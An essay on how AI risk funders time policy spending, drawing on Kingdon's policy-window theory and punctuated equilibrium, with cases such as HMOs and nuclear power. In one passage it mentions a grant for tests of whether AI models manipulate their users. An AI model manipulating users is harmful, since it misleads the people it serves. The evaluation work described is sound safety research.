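# Policy Windows and Punctuated Equilibrium in AI Risk Philanthropy

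## The argument for funding AI policy work before a window opens

AI risk philanthropy aims to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe. Foundations and wealthy individuals fund both technical research on AI systems and work on public policy. Policy funders have to decide when to spend, because governments ignore most subjects most of the time. A funder can pay for people and proposals years before any government wants them, or wait until a government takes an interest.

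Some prominent AI risk funders favour funding policy work early. Their reasoning resembles two theories from American political science. In John Kingdon's multiple streams theory, a measure advances when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and a favourable political moment meet. In Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones's theory of punctuated equilibrium, policy changes little for long periods and then changes a great deal at once. In this literature, the agenda is the short list of subjects that officials are seriously considering at a given time, and a policy window is a limited period in which advocates have an unusually good chance of persuading officials to consider or adopt a proposal.

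### The funders and their forecasts

Coefficient Giving is by far the largest funder in the field. It began as a project inside the charity evaluator GiveWell, then operated as Open Philanthropy until it changed its name on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. It has funded AI safety since 2015 and expects to commit more than $1 billion to that work in 2026.

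Founders Pledge, a nonprofit that helps entrepreneurs give money away, works on a much smaller scale. According to its *2025 Impact Report*, its Global Catastrophic Risks Fund granted about $1.7 million that year across nuclear, biological and AI risks. Besides this fund for current threats, its *Global Catastrophic Risks Program* includes a Patient Philanthropy Fund, which invests donations and holds them to use against future threats at a crucial moment that may be decades away.

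Longview Philanthropy mostly advises donors. Those who give over $1 million a year can take its grant recommendations or pay into its funds (*Bold philanthropy for a flourishing future*). Its *Frontier AI Fund* backed 18 organisations in its first nine months, and can pay for urgent opportunities as well as new organisations.

The AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) pools money from several donors to make grants quickly. JueYan Zhang, a former hedge fund manager, runs it, and Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang* dates its start to September 2023. It has raised more than $30 million and committed to more than 150 grants, according to Manifund's *AISTOF, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund*. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) welcomes other funders and acknowledges that they could correct Coefficient's blind spots. It cites AISTOF, which was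 already funding technical safety research while Coefficient was slow to scale up its own funding.

All this giving rests on a forecast about transformative AI, which *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, by Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, defines as AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2016 Coefficient, where Berger is chief executive, put the chance of such AI arriving by 2036 at 10% or more, an estimate that felt bold to its staff at the time. People with "short timelines" think transformative AI is likely within a few years.

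Coefficient Giving takes short timelines seriously but doesn't fund only projects that depend on them. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of its AI safety and biosecurity grantmaking expects transformative AI sooner than before, partly because of AI agents that write code and the leading AI companies' revenue growth. The same grantmaker thinks most of the grants would be worth making even if transformative AI took much longer. A separate team under Claire Zabel looks for projects that would help most if it comes soon (Coefficient Giving, *Claire Zabel*). Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) describes the overall AI portfolio as diversified, with no single theory of how to make AI go well.

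### What a foundation can buy

The law limits how much some foundations can do to promote legislation. In *Exploring Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* (2013), Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and later ran Open Philanthropy, named lobbying and elections as the two activities that some philanthropists may not freely fund. *We need unhobbled donors*, a May 2026 essay by someone who works on AI safety policy and communications, explains the American rules. Most AI safety money is "c3" money, which is tax-deductible for the donor and can pay for only limited lobbying. "c4" money is not deductible and has no such limit, but it is scarce. The law also caps direct gifts to a political campaign at $7,000 per donor, so the number of donors matters more for these gifts than how rich any one donor is.

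Funders still have plenty to pay for. Berger and Oehlsen sort Coefficient's AI grants into three groups. "Visibility" means finding out what AI systems can do, for instance by testing how well they can hack or design pathogens. "Safeguards" covers technical protections, safety standards, policy research and the think tanks that house the researchers. "Capacity" means fellowships, courses and career advice that bring more people into the field.

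For timing, the more important division is between capacity building and campaign spending. Capacity building pays for lasting assets, such as trained people, institutions, networks and worked-out proposals. (The term is broader here than Coefficient's label, since it also covers an unused draft bill at a think tank.) Campaign spending pays for work aimed at one current political opportunity, and that work has little value after the opportunity closes. Open Philanthropy's *U.S. Policy*, an older page about causes such as criminal justice and immigration, drew much the same distinction. It separated campaigns, which try to capitalise quickly on an opportunity, from work that builds coalitions, develops workable proposals and refines the evidence to improve the odds whenever an opportunity arises.

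Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes one grant for building capacity and another that is close to campaign spending. Future Matters, a Berlin nonprofit, received $301,600 to run standing coordination groups across roughly 130 organisations so they can respond together to the next major AI release, whenever it comes. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, received $100,000 for polling and communications to defend the UK's AI safety institutions during what Founders Pledge calls a "narrow window" of political vulnerability.

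Many grants fall in between. Founders Pledge also gave $500,000 to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, for tests of whether AI models will manipulate their users. The aim was to have the tests ready before the EU's AI Office gained enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. The deadline prompted the grant, but the tests still work after it. Funders considering any such grant can usefully ask what will remain after the deadline.

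### Five premises

The case for paying before a window opens comes apart into five claims. Funders tend to run several of them together.

1. Large policy changes come bunched in short openings.
2. Nobody can foresee the dates of those openings.
3. The proposals and people ready at the time shape what governments adopt.
4. Those proposals and people take years to build.
5. For AI, only one opening will count.

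*A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* (2026) gives an unusually full statement of premises 1 to 4 from inside a major funder. In it, Caleb Watney, head of public policy at Coefficient, sets out plans for a new team there. Watney's examples of bunching are American. The attacks of 11 September 2001 led to the PATRIOT Act and the Department of Homeland Security. The anthrax letters soon afterwards led to most of the country's modern biosecurity apparatus. The Soviet launch of Sputnik led to NASA, the research agency DARPA and the National Defense Education Act within a year. Watney thinks one or more such moments are possible, "if not likely", for AI in the coming years.

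Watney does not claim to know what would open a policy window. It could be a major cyberattack, a child safety crisis, a startling advance by a Chinese laboratory, or something nobody has predicted. Open Philanthropy had long before made the general point that it is hard to tell where political opportunities will arise, and added that it is also hard to tell how long they will last. For this reason, and because it had seen changes that looked impossible happen quickly, it gave less weight to whether a cause looked politically feasible at the time of choosing.

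Premise 3 is a claim about what happens inside the opening. Legislators in a hurry reach for what already exists. Watney lists what they will find if nobody has prepared: panic, symbolic legislation, rules written by industry, overreaction aimed at the wrong target. The blogger gabsherm, in *The Pre-Positioning Problem* (2026), offers three cases of prepared material winning out:

- The bank rescue of 2008 passed within days, on terms built largely around a proposal that the Treasury had drafted months earlier.
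- A 2022 law that makes operators of critical infrastructure report cyberattacks drew heavily on a commission's list of more than 80 recommendations. The commission had published that list nine months before news broke of the SolarWinds hack, the breach that prompted the law.
- Surveillance proposals that had been waiting for political support became the backbone of the PATRIOT Act.

As gabsherm points out, the text in all three cases came through relationships inside government. The cases are therefore better evidence that prepared proposals win than that a foundation's grantees can prepare the winning proposals.

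Premise 4 is about how long preparation takes. Drafting a bill may take only months, but building trust takes longer. *We need unhobbled donors* says institutions ideally need years to build a track record with policymakers and the press, and that late money is a poor substitute. Coefficient says organisations also need time to hire and plan as they grow, so it values a dollar that reaches them today above one that reaches them in two years. Berger's letter gives the example of MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. It was a side project of some Stanford-affiliated students when Open Philanthropy first gave it $250,000 in 2019, and its first cohort had five fellows. By 2026 it was running several cohorts a year of around 100 fellows each.

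Premise 5 is harder to attribute to a specific source. *We need unhobbled donors* comes closest, though it refers to windows in the plural. It warns that "political windows are closing", that money arriving after they close will have much less effect on policy, and that the years to 2028 will set the conditions for what follows. Two independent arguments could support the premise. The first is that if transformative AI arrives within a few years, there may be no time for a second window. The second is lock-in, the idea that whoever frames the issue first, or writes the first major law, sets the terms for everything after it.

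Others accept most of the argument but not premise 5. gabsherm expects a "handful" of windows over the next few years, each important because a bad outcome in one would worsen the conditions for the next. Watney is wary of treating AI policy as a one-shot game that awaits a master plan, and expects a messy series of decisions by institutions that repeatedly have to revise their positions. The title of Watney's essay comes from John von Neumann, who in 1955 rejected grand solutions to the dangers of nuclear weapons and climate engineering in favour of "a long sequence of small, correct decisions".

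Premises 1 to 4 can all be true while premise 5 is false. Suppose openings for AI legislation come suddenly in 2027, 2031 and 2036, and each favours whoever has a good draft and a trusted expert ready. An institute that opens in 2026 and becomes effective in 2029 misses the first opening but is ready for the other two, while money spent on a 2027 campaign is no longer available for them. A funder should then build steadily and keep some money in reserve. Now suppose that only the 2027 opening matters. The institute was a waste, and every dollar should have gone to whatever could affect the result in 2027, mostly work by existing organisations. Premises 1 to 4 hold in both cases, but the advice to the funder is nearly opposite.

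### Three grades of evidence for influence

A funder can reason like Kingdon or Baumgartner without having read either. The idea that political change is easier at some times than at others is old, and grantmakers could easily have reached it from experience. Whether the theories influenced any funding is a separate question from whether they are right, and the evidence about their influence comes in three grades.

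The strongest evidence is explicit citation, where a funder names the theory or its authors while explaining what it funds. Watney does this in an essay that uses the phrase "punctuated equilibrium", explains it and builds a funding plan on it, though the essay credits "political scientists" rather than naming Baumgartner and Jones. Such a citation shows that the funder knows the theory and finds it useful in public argument, but not that the funder would have made different grants without it. Gabsherm's essay names Kingdon, but gabsherm is not a funder, so this is evidence only that Kingdon's theory circulates among people who work on AI policy.

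Documented indirect influence is the middle grade. It applies when a record shows that a funder's staff read the theorists, met them or took advice from people who had, but the grants themselves cite no theory. Karnofsky left such a record in 2013. After a journalist recommended Baumgartner's book *Lobbying and Policy Change*, several of Karnofsky's colleagues read it, and he talked to Baumgartner himself. That November, *How to Approach Policy-Oriented Philanthropy* (Karnofsky, 2013) described a strategy of building up organisations over a decade or more so that they are ready when an unpredictable political moment arrives. Karnofsky took the strategy from an essay by Steven Teles and Mark Schmitt, and said that conversations with them and with Baumgartner had reinforced it. This connects one author of punctuated equilibrium to the thinking of the future Open Philanthropy, but not to AI,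 which was not among the eleven policy issues that Karnofsky went on to review.

The weakest grade is resemblance, meaning similar words or reasoning with no known link. In Giving What We Can's *Election Candidate*, a 2023 profile, the Founders Pledge fund describes itself as working to "seize policy windows quickly", using Kingdon's term without mentioning him. Coefficient's "narrow window" is a weaker resemblance, because the window is not always political. In October 2025 it meant a period in which donations would go unusually far. In the November announcement of Coefficient's new name, it meant the time left to put technical and policy safeguards in place, a deadline set by the technology. AI companies have also picked up the phrase. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, called on Congress to act before it adjourned, and his *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026)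 described a closing chance to set up safeguards before AI outruns the institutions meant to govern it. "Policy window" is now ordinary political English, and someone who uses it may never have heard of the theory.

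## 1972 to 1995: Kingdon's three streams and the policy window

Kingdon's theory began with research on universities. Cohen, March and Olsen (1972), in *A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice*, called universities "organized anarchies", organisations whose members have vague and inconsistent goals, don't really understand how their institution works, and drift in and out of decisions as their other commitments allow. They thought every organisation is like this part of the time, and that it is especially noticeable in public ones.

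Cohen and colleagues pictured four streams running through an organisation more or less independently: problems, solutions, participants, and "choice opportunities", the occasions when the organisation has to produce a decision because a contract needs signing or a post needs filling. They thought decisions were often poorly described by the usual picture, in which someone notices a problem, lists the options, weighs the consequences and chooses. In their model, people push solutions before anyone has the matching problem. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a computer, which they describe as an answer looking for a question. Each choice opportunity is a garbage can into which participants throw whatever problems and solutions they have to hand. The result depends on what is in the can and which other cans are available.

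They then simulated the process on a computer. Ten decision makers face ten choices and twenty problems over twenty periods. One choice and two problems arrive in each of the first ten periods, in random order. Each problem takes 1.1 units of energy to solve under a light load, 2.2 under a moderate one and 3.3 under a heavy one. A choice is made once the people working on it have supplied enough energy to solve every problem attached to it, with 40% of their energy discounted because solutions are imperfect. In each period, every participant and every problem moves to whichever available choice is closest to completion.

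Under that last rule, an organisation can make a decision that solves nothing. Suppose three problems are attached to one choice under a moderate load. The choice needs 6.6 units of energy and has received 4. Then another choice gets closer to completion, and all three problems move there. The abandoned choice now needs no energy, so it goes through at once. The authors called this "flight". In "oversight", participants make a choice quickly, before any problem has reached it. Flight and oversight were both common across the 324 versions of the simulation, and decisions that solved problems were the most common type only under fairly restrictive conditions. Under the heavy load, the organisation had exactly enough energy in total to solve all twenty problems (66 units), but it fell short because so much of the energy went to the wrong choice at the wrong time.

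Timing therefore matters a great deal in this model, but outcomes also depend on the rules for who can take part in each choice and which problems can reach it. When the simulation varied these rules, the results changed. Kingdon kept both parts of "organized anarchy" when he applied the idea to the American federal government, but he put more weight on "organized" than on "anarchy".

### Kingdon's evidence

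Kingdon, a political scientist at the University of Michigan, published *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* in 1984. He wanted to know why officials take up some subjects and ignore others. His main evidence was 247 interviews, in four rounds from 1976 to 1979, with congressional staff, civil servants, political appointees, lobbyists, journalists, consultants and academics. All of them worked on federal health or transportation policy. Because he asked each year what was occupying them, he could track which subjects gained and lost attention. He added 23 case studies, including some of proposals that made no progress.

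This is good evidence about two areas of American policy in the late 1970s. The second edition, in 1995, added three later cases: Ronald Reagan's 1981 budget, the 1986 tax reform and Bill Clinton's 1993 health care plan. All three subjects had already reached the top of the agenda when Kingdon picked them, so they illustrate the theory more than they test it.

Others have since applied the framework well beyond Washington. In *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis counted 334 journal articles that applied it between 2014 and 2022, and they repeat an earlier review's complaint that these researchers use the same terms without agreeing on what they mean. Brandon Perry and Risto Uuk applied it to AI risk in 2019. Policy institutes still teach it to officials. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) offers four strategies for getting a measure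 adopted, to be chosen according to the state of the problem, the policy and the politics.

Kingdon separates the agenda from the "alternatives", the proposals that officials seriously consider once a subject is on the agenda. Presidents, their senior appointees and prominent members of Congress largely set the agenda. Academics, career officials, congressional staff and analysts for interest groups, who mostly work out of public view, generate the alternatives. Researchers and consultants came up as important in 66% of his interviews, fewer than interest groups (84%) but far more than the mass media (26%). Researchers and consultants mainly influenced the alternatives, and their influence was stronger over the long run than the short.

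Foundations mostly pay for people of this kind. If Kingdon is right, a foundation that supports a think tank can reasonably hope to affect what a government chooses, but has much less hope of affecting when the government starts to consider an issue.

### The problem stream

People put up with many bad conditions. In Kingdon's terms, a condition becomes a problem only when people believe that somebody should do something about it. He found three main ways that officials come to notice conditions.

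Indicators are the figures that agencies and researchers track, such as highway deaths, infant mortality or the cost of a programme. Officials use them to judge the size of a problem and, above all, whether it is getting worse. A problem that people can count has an advantage over one they can't, so advocates work hard to devise a measure and get others to accept it.

A focusing event brings a problem to officials' attention more quickly. When the Penn Central railroad went bankrupt in 1970, federal officials suddenly had to deal with railway troubles they had been able to leave alone. Such crises mattered more in transportation than in health, because railways fail and aeroplanes crash in public, while patients fall ill one at a time. Even so, Kingdon found that a disaster seldom puts a subject on the agenda by itself. It has to confirm an existing worry, prompt someone to look for a wider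 problem, or closely follow similar events.

Feedback is what officials learn from existing programmes. They read evaluations, hear complaints that constituents bring to congressional offices, and find while running a programme that it costs too much or has unintended effects.

Officials can agree on all of this and still disagree about what kind of problem they have. In the 1970s they argued about public transport for disabled people. Officials who saw it as a transport problem could solve it fairly cheaply with vans that passengers booked by telephone, while those who saw it as a civil rights problem wanted every bus and subway station made accessible, which would cost far more. Both groups had the same facts, but the category they chose largely determined which proposals made sense.

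Problems can also lose attention without being solved. Officials may think they have dealt with a problem, or may have tried, failed and moved on. Sometimes people get used to it.

### The policy stream

Specialists work on proposals all the time, whether or not politicians are interested. Kingdon compares the ideas circulating among them to molecules in the "primeval soup" from which life emerged. In first-edition passages reproduced in the University of Utah's *Garbage Can*, specialists try out ideas over lunch, circulate papers, hold hearings and draft bills. They amend a proposal in response to reactions and float it again. New proposals more often recombine old ideas than introduce wholly new ones.

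Kingdon writes that people often produce solutions to keep their jobs or expand their offices, rather than in response to any problem. This corresponds to the stream of solutions in the garbage can model. It's a useful caution for anyone who judges a policy institute by the number of proposals it publishes.

Most ideas die. Those that survive tend to pass three tests:

- **Technical feasibility.** Specialists have to believe that the proposal would work and that someone has thought through the details of running it.
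- **Acceptable values.** The proposal has to fit what specialists in the field think is fair, efficient and a proper job for government.
- **Tolerable cost.** The budget has to be able to bear it. Specialists also drop ideas that they expect the public or elected politicians to reject.

Passing these tests takes time partly because people need to get used to a new idea, a process Kingdon calls "softening up". Advocates give speeches, publish studies and introduce bills that they know will fail, so that the proposal is familiar by the time it has a chance. They are trying to reach both the public and other specialists, whose early objections can kill a proposal before a politician sees it. Kingdon says this process often takes years and may never end.

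Economists' case against airline regulation went through such a process. They had argued for years that federal control of fares and routes kept prices high. By the time politicians took an interest in the mid-1970s, most specialists outside the industry agreed, and the critics could point to cheaper fares on flights within California and Texas, which federal regulators did not control.

So Kingdon supports the fourth premise of the funders' argument, that good proposals take years to prepare, at least for the fields he studied. He also found that specialists rarely unite behind one answer. They arrive at a short list, so a proposal that a funder has paid for still has rivals even if it makes the list.

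### The politics stream

The politics stream moves to its own rhythm, and Kingdon divides it into three parts.

The "national mood" is politicians' sense of what the country will accept. They pick it up from their mail, from meetings in their districts and from election results, and it can differ from what polls show. In the late 1970s many officials in Washington believed the public had turned against expensive new programmes, so they were wary of proposing any.

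Politicians weigh the balance of forces among organised interests. Leaders can go ahead if the influential groups mostly agree, but if those groups conflict, leaders estimate how much a fight would hurt them politically. Groups are most effective at protecting programmes that already benefit them.

Turnover covers changes of president, of seats in Congress and of the officials who run agencies and committees. A new president can move a subject up the agenda or take it off within weeks. Lyndon Johnson's landslide in 1964 brought in a Congress that passed Medicare and much other legislation that earlier Congresses had blocked.

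Kingdon thought that the national mood and elections together did more than organised interests to set the agenda. Once a subject was on the agenda, those interests mattered much more, because they could often block a proposal or change it to suit themselves. Policy specialists try to persuade each other with evidence and argument, whereas politicians reach agreement by bargaining. A senator joins a coalition in return for something, or for fear of being left out of the deal.

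### Coupling the streams

Kingdon distinguishes the governmental agenda, the list of subjects getting serious attention, from the "decision agenda", the much shorter list of subjects on which officials are about to act, for instance because a bill is moving through Congress. A recognised problem or a change in politics can be enough to put a subject on the governmental agenda, where it can stay for a long time. It has its best chance of reaching the decision agenda when someone couples all three streams, and without a workable proposal it is unlikely to stay there long.

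Policy entrepreneurs do the coupling. They invest their time, energy, reputation or money in a proposal. Kingdon found them in Congress, government agencies, lobbying firms and universities. He judged them very or somewhat important in 15 of his 23 cases and unimportant in only three. Successful ones had some claim to a hearing, such as expertise or high office, and had political connections or negotiating skill. Above all, they were persistent, giving talk after talk and keeping the proposal ready for a chance that might not come for years.

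Advocates were also flexible about which problem a proposal was meant to solve. Those who wanted federal money for city buses and subways first presented it as a cure for traffic jams. They later presented largely the same proposal as a way to reduce pollution, when air pollution became the main concern, and as a way to save energy after the oil shortages of the 1970s.

This reverses the usual order, in which a problem comes first and people then look for an answer. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain that the usual order often fails because officials' attention may have jumped to another problem before anyone can work out a solution from scratch. A policy analyst Kingdon interviewed, quoted in Crossley's *The opening of a policy window* (2022), compared advocates to "surfers waiting for the big wave", who will miss it if they aren't ready to paddle when it arrives.

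### A worked case: the health maintenance organisation

Kingdon traces how an old proposal, the health maintenance organisation (HMO), became law. An HMO collects a fixed fee from each member and provides whatever medical care they need. Kaiser Permanente in California had offered this arrangement to the public since 1945, long before the term HMO existed, as "prepaid group practice". Supporters said that doctors paid a fixed sum have no reason to order unnecessary treatment. Organised medicine had fought the arrangement for decades, and the federal government had mostly left it alone.

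The problem came from the federal budget. In 1965 Congress had created Medicare for the elderly and Medicaid for the poor, and both cost far more than expected. By 1969 officials in Richard Nixon's new administration were calling medical costs a crisis. They had plenty of figures to support this but no plan of their own.

The lack of a plan was politically awkward for the administration because Senator Edward Kennedy and other Democrats were preparing a national health insurance bill. The administration wanted an alternative that would restrain costs without a large new government programme.

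Paul Ellwood was a doctor who ran a rehabilitation foundation in Minneapolis. At a meeting with health department officials in Washington in February 1970, he argued that the government should encourage prepaid plans to compete with conventional medicine. He also suggested a new name, "health maintenance organization", which was not associated with earlier disputes. The scheme suited Republicans because it was private and competitive, and working examples in California and elsewhere showed that it was feasible.

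The department took up the idea almost at once. In March 1970 it proposed letting Medicare patients join such plans, and in February 1971 Nixon made HMOs a centrepiece of a message to Congress on health. Congress took nearly three years to pass the legislation, and Nixon signed the Health Maintenance Organization Act in December 1973. The act gave new plans grants and loans. It also required employers that had 25 or more workers and offered health insurance to include a qualified HMO among the choices if one operated nearby.

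The case fits the third premise well, since officials adopted the idea that was ready. But Ellwood did not get the law he wanted. Congress imposed benefit and enrolment requirements that made the plans expensive to run, and had to relax the rules in 1976 because so few plans were willing to meet them. Having a ready idea gave Ellwood little control over what happened after officials adopted it. The idea was ready because practitioners had spent a quarter of a century running prepaid plans, not because of a recent burst of preparation. Ellwood's own contribution was to repackage the plans for the right officials at the right time.

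The idea of a brief window also describes only part of the timing. Ellwood had weeks to get the proposal onto the administration's agenda, but passing it into law then took almost four years, with many chances to amend or stop it.

### What opens and closes a window

In Kingdon's account, either the problem stream or the politics stream opens a policy window. A disaster or a worsening indicator can open one, as can an election, a new committee chair or a shift in the national mood, but a good proposal does not open one by itself. When a problem opens the window, officials look for a solution to it, whereas a new administration usually arrives with favourite proposals and looks for problems to attach them to.

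Some windows open on a schedule. Congress passes a budget every year. It also writes many laws with an expiry date, so it has to take up the highway programme, for example, every few years whether or not anyone is interested. A summary by the political scientists Daniel Béland and Michael Howlett, quoted in the online note *Focusing Event*, also lists periodic elections and budget deadlines, along with crises and accidents, among the things that open windows in Kingdon's theory.

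The second premise, that nobody can foresee when windows will open, is therefore too strong if it covers every kind of window. Advocates can plan for a budget or a renewal years ahead. Founders Pledge timed its grant to FAR.AI for the EU enforcement date, which is a similar scheduled opening. Kingdon's theory better supports the premise for crises and swings of mood, the kind of openings Watney has in mind. Even a scheduled window guarantees only that officials will make a decision, and they may well decide to carry on as before.

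Policy entrepreneurs can sometimes create a window by attaching their proposal to someone else's bill. Presidents since Franklin Roosevelt had proposed charging barge companies for using federal waterways, and the companies had always defeated the proposals. In 1977 the companies badly wanted Congress to pay for rebuilding a lock and dam on the Mississippi at Alton, Illinois. Senator Pete Domenici made the project conditional on a tax on their fuel, and Congress passed the combined measure in 1978. The dam bill served as a garbage can in the sense of the 1972 model, because it was a choice that had to be made and Domenici added an old solution to it.

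Windows close for several reasons. Participants may feel that they have dealt with the problem, even if they only passed a weak law. They may fail to get action and decide not to put more time or political capital into it. The event that opened the window may fade from the news, or the sympathetic official may leave. Sometimes no proposal is available. Paying for proposals in advance can remove only this last reason.

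People also misjudge whether a window is open. After Jimmy Carter won the presidency in 1976 with a Democratic Congress, supporters of national health insurance had good reason to think that one had opened. Carter and Senator Edward Kennedy put forward rival plans in 1979, but by then the administration was preoccupied with inflation and the deficit, and neither plan passed. Kingdon concludes from cases like this that a window depends partly on the perceptions of the participants, who can disagree at the time about whether it is open.

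When a policy window opens, advocates of related causes try to attach their own proposals, just as problems attach to a promising choice in the garbage can model. These additions can cause the original measure to fail. Windows are scarce partly because officials have limited time and leaders hold some subjects back to avoid endangering others.

Success in one field can nevertheless open a window in the next, which Kingdon calls "spillover". Congress deregulated the airlines in 1978 and both trucking and the railways in 1980. Politicians learned from the first victory that deregulation could win them credit, and advocates came out of it with an experienced coalition and arguments they could reuse. Because of the precedent, defenders of trucking regulation also had to explain why their industry deserved protection that airlines had lost. Spillover works best when people see the two subjects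 as belonging to the same category, and advocates tend to hurry from one to the next before momentum fades.

Spillover gives reasons both for and against the fifth premise, that only one window will matter for AI. Kingdon thought that once a law establishes a new principle, later arguments start from that principle, and the inertia that used to block change now protects it. This lends some support to the lock-in argument, because the first major law in a field may matter more than its immediate provisions suggest. But spillover also makes further windows more likely. For example, advocates of trucking deregulation who had no part in the fight over airline deregulation were better placed after it than before.

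### How long windows last and whether they return

Kingdon says that windows open infrequently and don't stay open long, but he doesn't give a typical length. He comes closest when he describes the early period of a new administration, when officials are asking what to do first and the president's standing is high. After that, he expects the chances for major proposals to shrink. His other windows last as long as attention, personnel and patience hold out, which can't be converted into a number of months.

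Kingdon is just as clear that more windows will open. In a passage quoted in Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*, he says that advocates who cannot or do not use one opportunity should bide their time until the next. His metaphor also implies that windows recur. Hudson notes in *Policy Windows*, citing a 2008 summary by Brunner, that the word comes from space flight, where a crew that misses its launch window has to wait, possibly for a long time, until the planets line up again.

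Cairney and Zahariadis read Kingdon as saying that many windows for major change open, but most close before anyone can exploit them. This seems to conflict with Kingdon's remark that windows open infrequently. Both can be true if windows are rare for any one subject but common across government as a whole. In that case, a funder who cares about a single subject would see few of them.

Health insurance illustrates how rarely policy windows open. Carter and Kennedy failed to get a national plan through Congress in 1979, and no president made one a priority again until 1993, in the push that Kingdon added to the second edition. Advocates who had kept their institutions going through those fourteen years had a second chance, though Clinton's plan failed as well. Kingdon's book contains no case of a subject whose first window was also its last. It also contains no subject with the kind of deadline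 that people with short AI timelines expect, and Kingdon's interviews don't give a rate at which windows open for a new technology.

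## 1993 to 2009: punctuated equilibrium and why policy changes in jumps

Kingdon explained how a proposal gets through a window, but he said less about why a subject can go for decades without one. Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones, political scientists then at Texas A&M University, wanted a single theory to explain both the quiet decades and the sudden changes. They borrowed the name "punctuated equilibrium" from palaeontology, where Niles Eldredge and Stephen Jay Gould had argued in 1972 that most species barely change for most of their history and that new ones appear in short bursts.

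Baumgartner and Jones published *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* in 1993. Their proposal for the book, *The Politics of Disequilibrium* (Baumgartner and Jones 1991), listed eight subjects to follow over 50 to 80 years: nuclear power, pesticides, urban affairs, smoking, car safety, air transport, drug and alcohol abuse, and child abuse. They counted press articles, congressional hearings and interest groups, and compared the trends with what governments did. This let them see settled policies form and fall apart, which Kingdon could not do with interviews covering only four years.

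### Policy monopolies, images and venues

A government has far more subjects to deal with than its leaders can discuss, so it leaves most of them to small communities of specialists: agency officials, a few legislators, and the industries or professions concerned. Baumgartner, Jones and colleagues (2006), in *Essays on Policy Dynamics*, call these communities "subsystems". Together they can handle thousands of subjects at once, out of public view, while Congress as a whole and the president handle only a few at a time.

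A policy monopoly is a subsystem that one interest dominates. It needs an institution with recognised responsibility for the subject and a supporting idea that its members can explain simply and connect to a value most people share. Baumgartner and Jones call the accepted way of understanding a policy its "image", a mixture of fact and emotional appeal. Pesticides, for example, can mean bigger harvests or cancer. Facts support both images, but the public tends to focus on one at a time.

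A "venue" is an institution with the authority to decide, such as a congressional committee, an agency, a court or a state government. The image affects which venues can claim a subject. If smoking is about farm incomes, it belongs to the agriculture committees. If it is about lung disease, the health committees have a claim, and they will listen to different witnesses. Advocates who lose in one venue therefore look for another that is more receptive to their image of the problem.

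In normal times a policy monopoly works by negative feedback, which Baumgartner and colleagues compare to a thermostat. When someone complains, the specialists adjust a rule or a payment, and the complaint dies down before outsiders take an interest, so policy changes only slightly.

Positive feedback, by contrast, makes each change increase the chance of another. American crime policy went through this in the late 1960s. The federal government had played a fairly modest role until press coverage of crime, congressional hearings on it and the share of Americans who named it as the country's most important problem all rose together, while riots broke out in many cities. Congress passed the Omnibus Crime Control and Safe Streets Act in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. Crime itself was also rising, but Baumgartner and colleagues put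 more weight on how the three kinds of attention reinforced each other, without trying to say which came first. After 1968 the three trends diverged, and specialists regained control of the issue.

Baumgartner and colleagues regard this kind of attention as a precondition for a large change. It does not guarantee one, since opponents often weaken reforms at the decision stage.

### The rise and fall of the nuclear power monopoly

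Civilian nuclear power is the book's fullest case. In 1946 Congress created two bodies to control atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) ran the weapons programme and, after a 1954 law allowed private companies to own reactors, both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with members from both houses of Congress, handled nearly all the legislation. The industry, its regulator and its overseers in Congress all wanted more reactors.

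Nuclear power's public image suited the people in the monopoly. The slogan was "atoms for peace", and Americans expected electricity "too cheap to meter". In 1957 Congress limited the industry's liability for accidents, which made private investment possible. For most of the next decade, few people outside the monopoly saw any reason to interfere.

In the late 1960s some of the AEC's own scientists began to question reactor safety, and people living near proposed plants began to contest their licences. Press coverage turned from progress to accidents, radiation and waste. Opponents carried this new image into venues that the monopoly did not control. In a 1971 case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC had to take environmental damage seriously before licensing a reactor. State governments and other congressional committees also claimed a say.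 Congress passed a law in 1974 that abolished the AEC and gave its regulatory work to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and in 1977 it abolished the Joint Committee.

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the most famous event in the history of American nuclear power, happened in March 1979. The monopoly was gone by then, and utilities had already placed their last new reactor order for about thirty years. Dating the window by the disaster would therefore put it years too late.

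Utilities also had commercial reasons to cancel reactors, because growth in demand for electricity slowed after the 1973 oil crisis and reactors became much more expensive to build. This explanation is hard to separate from the one based on image and venue, because tighter regulation was one cause of the higher costs.

### Waves of enthusiasm and waves of criticism

The nuclear case contains both of the ways in which Baumgartner and Jones think a subject can rise onto the agenda.

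In a wave of enthusiasm for a new technology or promised solution, officials set up agencies, programmes and committees to promote it, usually with help from the industry that will benefit. The public soon stops paying attention, but the new institutions carry on. Something similar happened with pesticides. In 1957 officials at the Department of Agriculture convinced others that they could eradicate the fire ant, and the government sprayed almost the entire South from the air.

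In a wave of criticism, opponents try to break up an existing arrangement by drawing in outsiders, attacking its image and taking the fight to other venues. Baumgartner and Jones named this pattern after E. E. Schattschneider, a political scientist who had pointed out in 1960 that the losing side in a fight has good reason to involve the audience. Involving a larger audience can also backfire, since a group that lost before a small one may lose by more. Baumgartner and colleagues cite research on immigration policy in Europe, where supporters of immigrants' rights won in national courts and their opponents then appealed to European Union institutions to weaken those victories.

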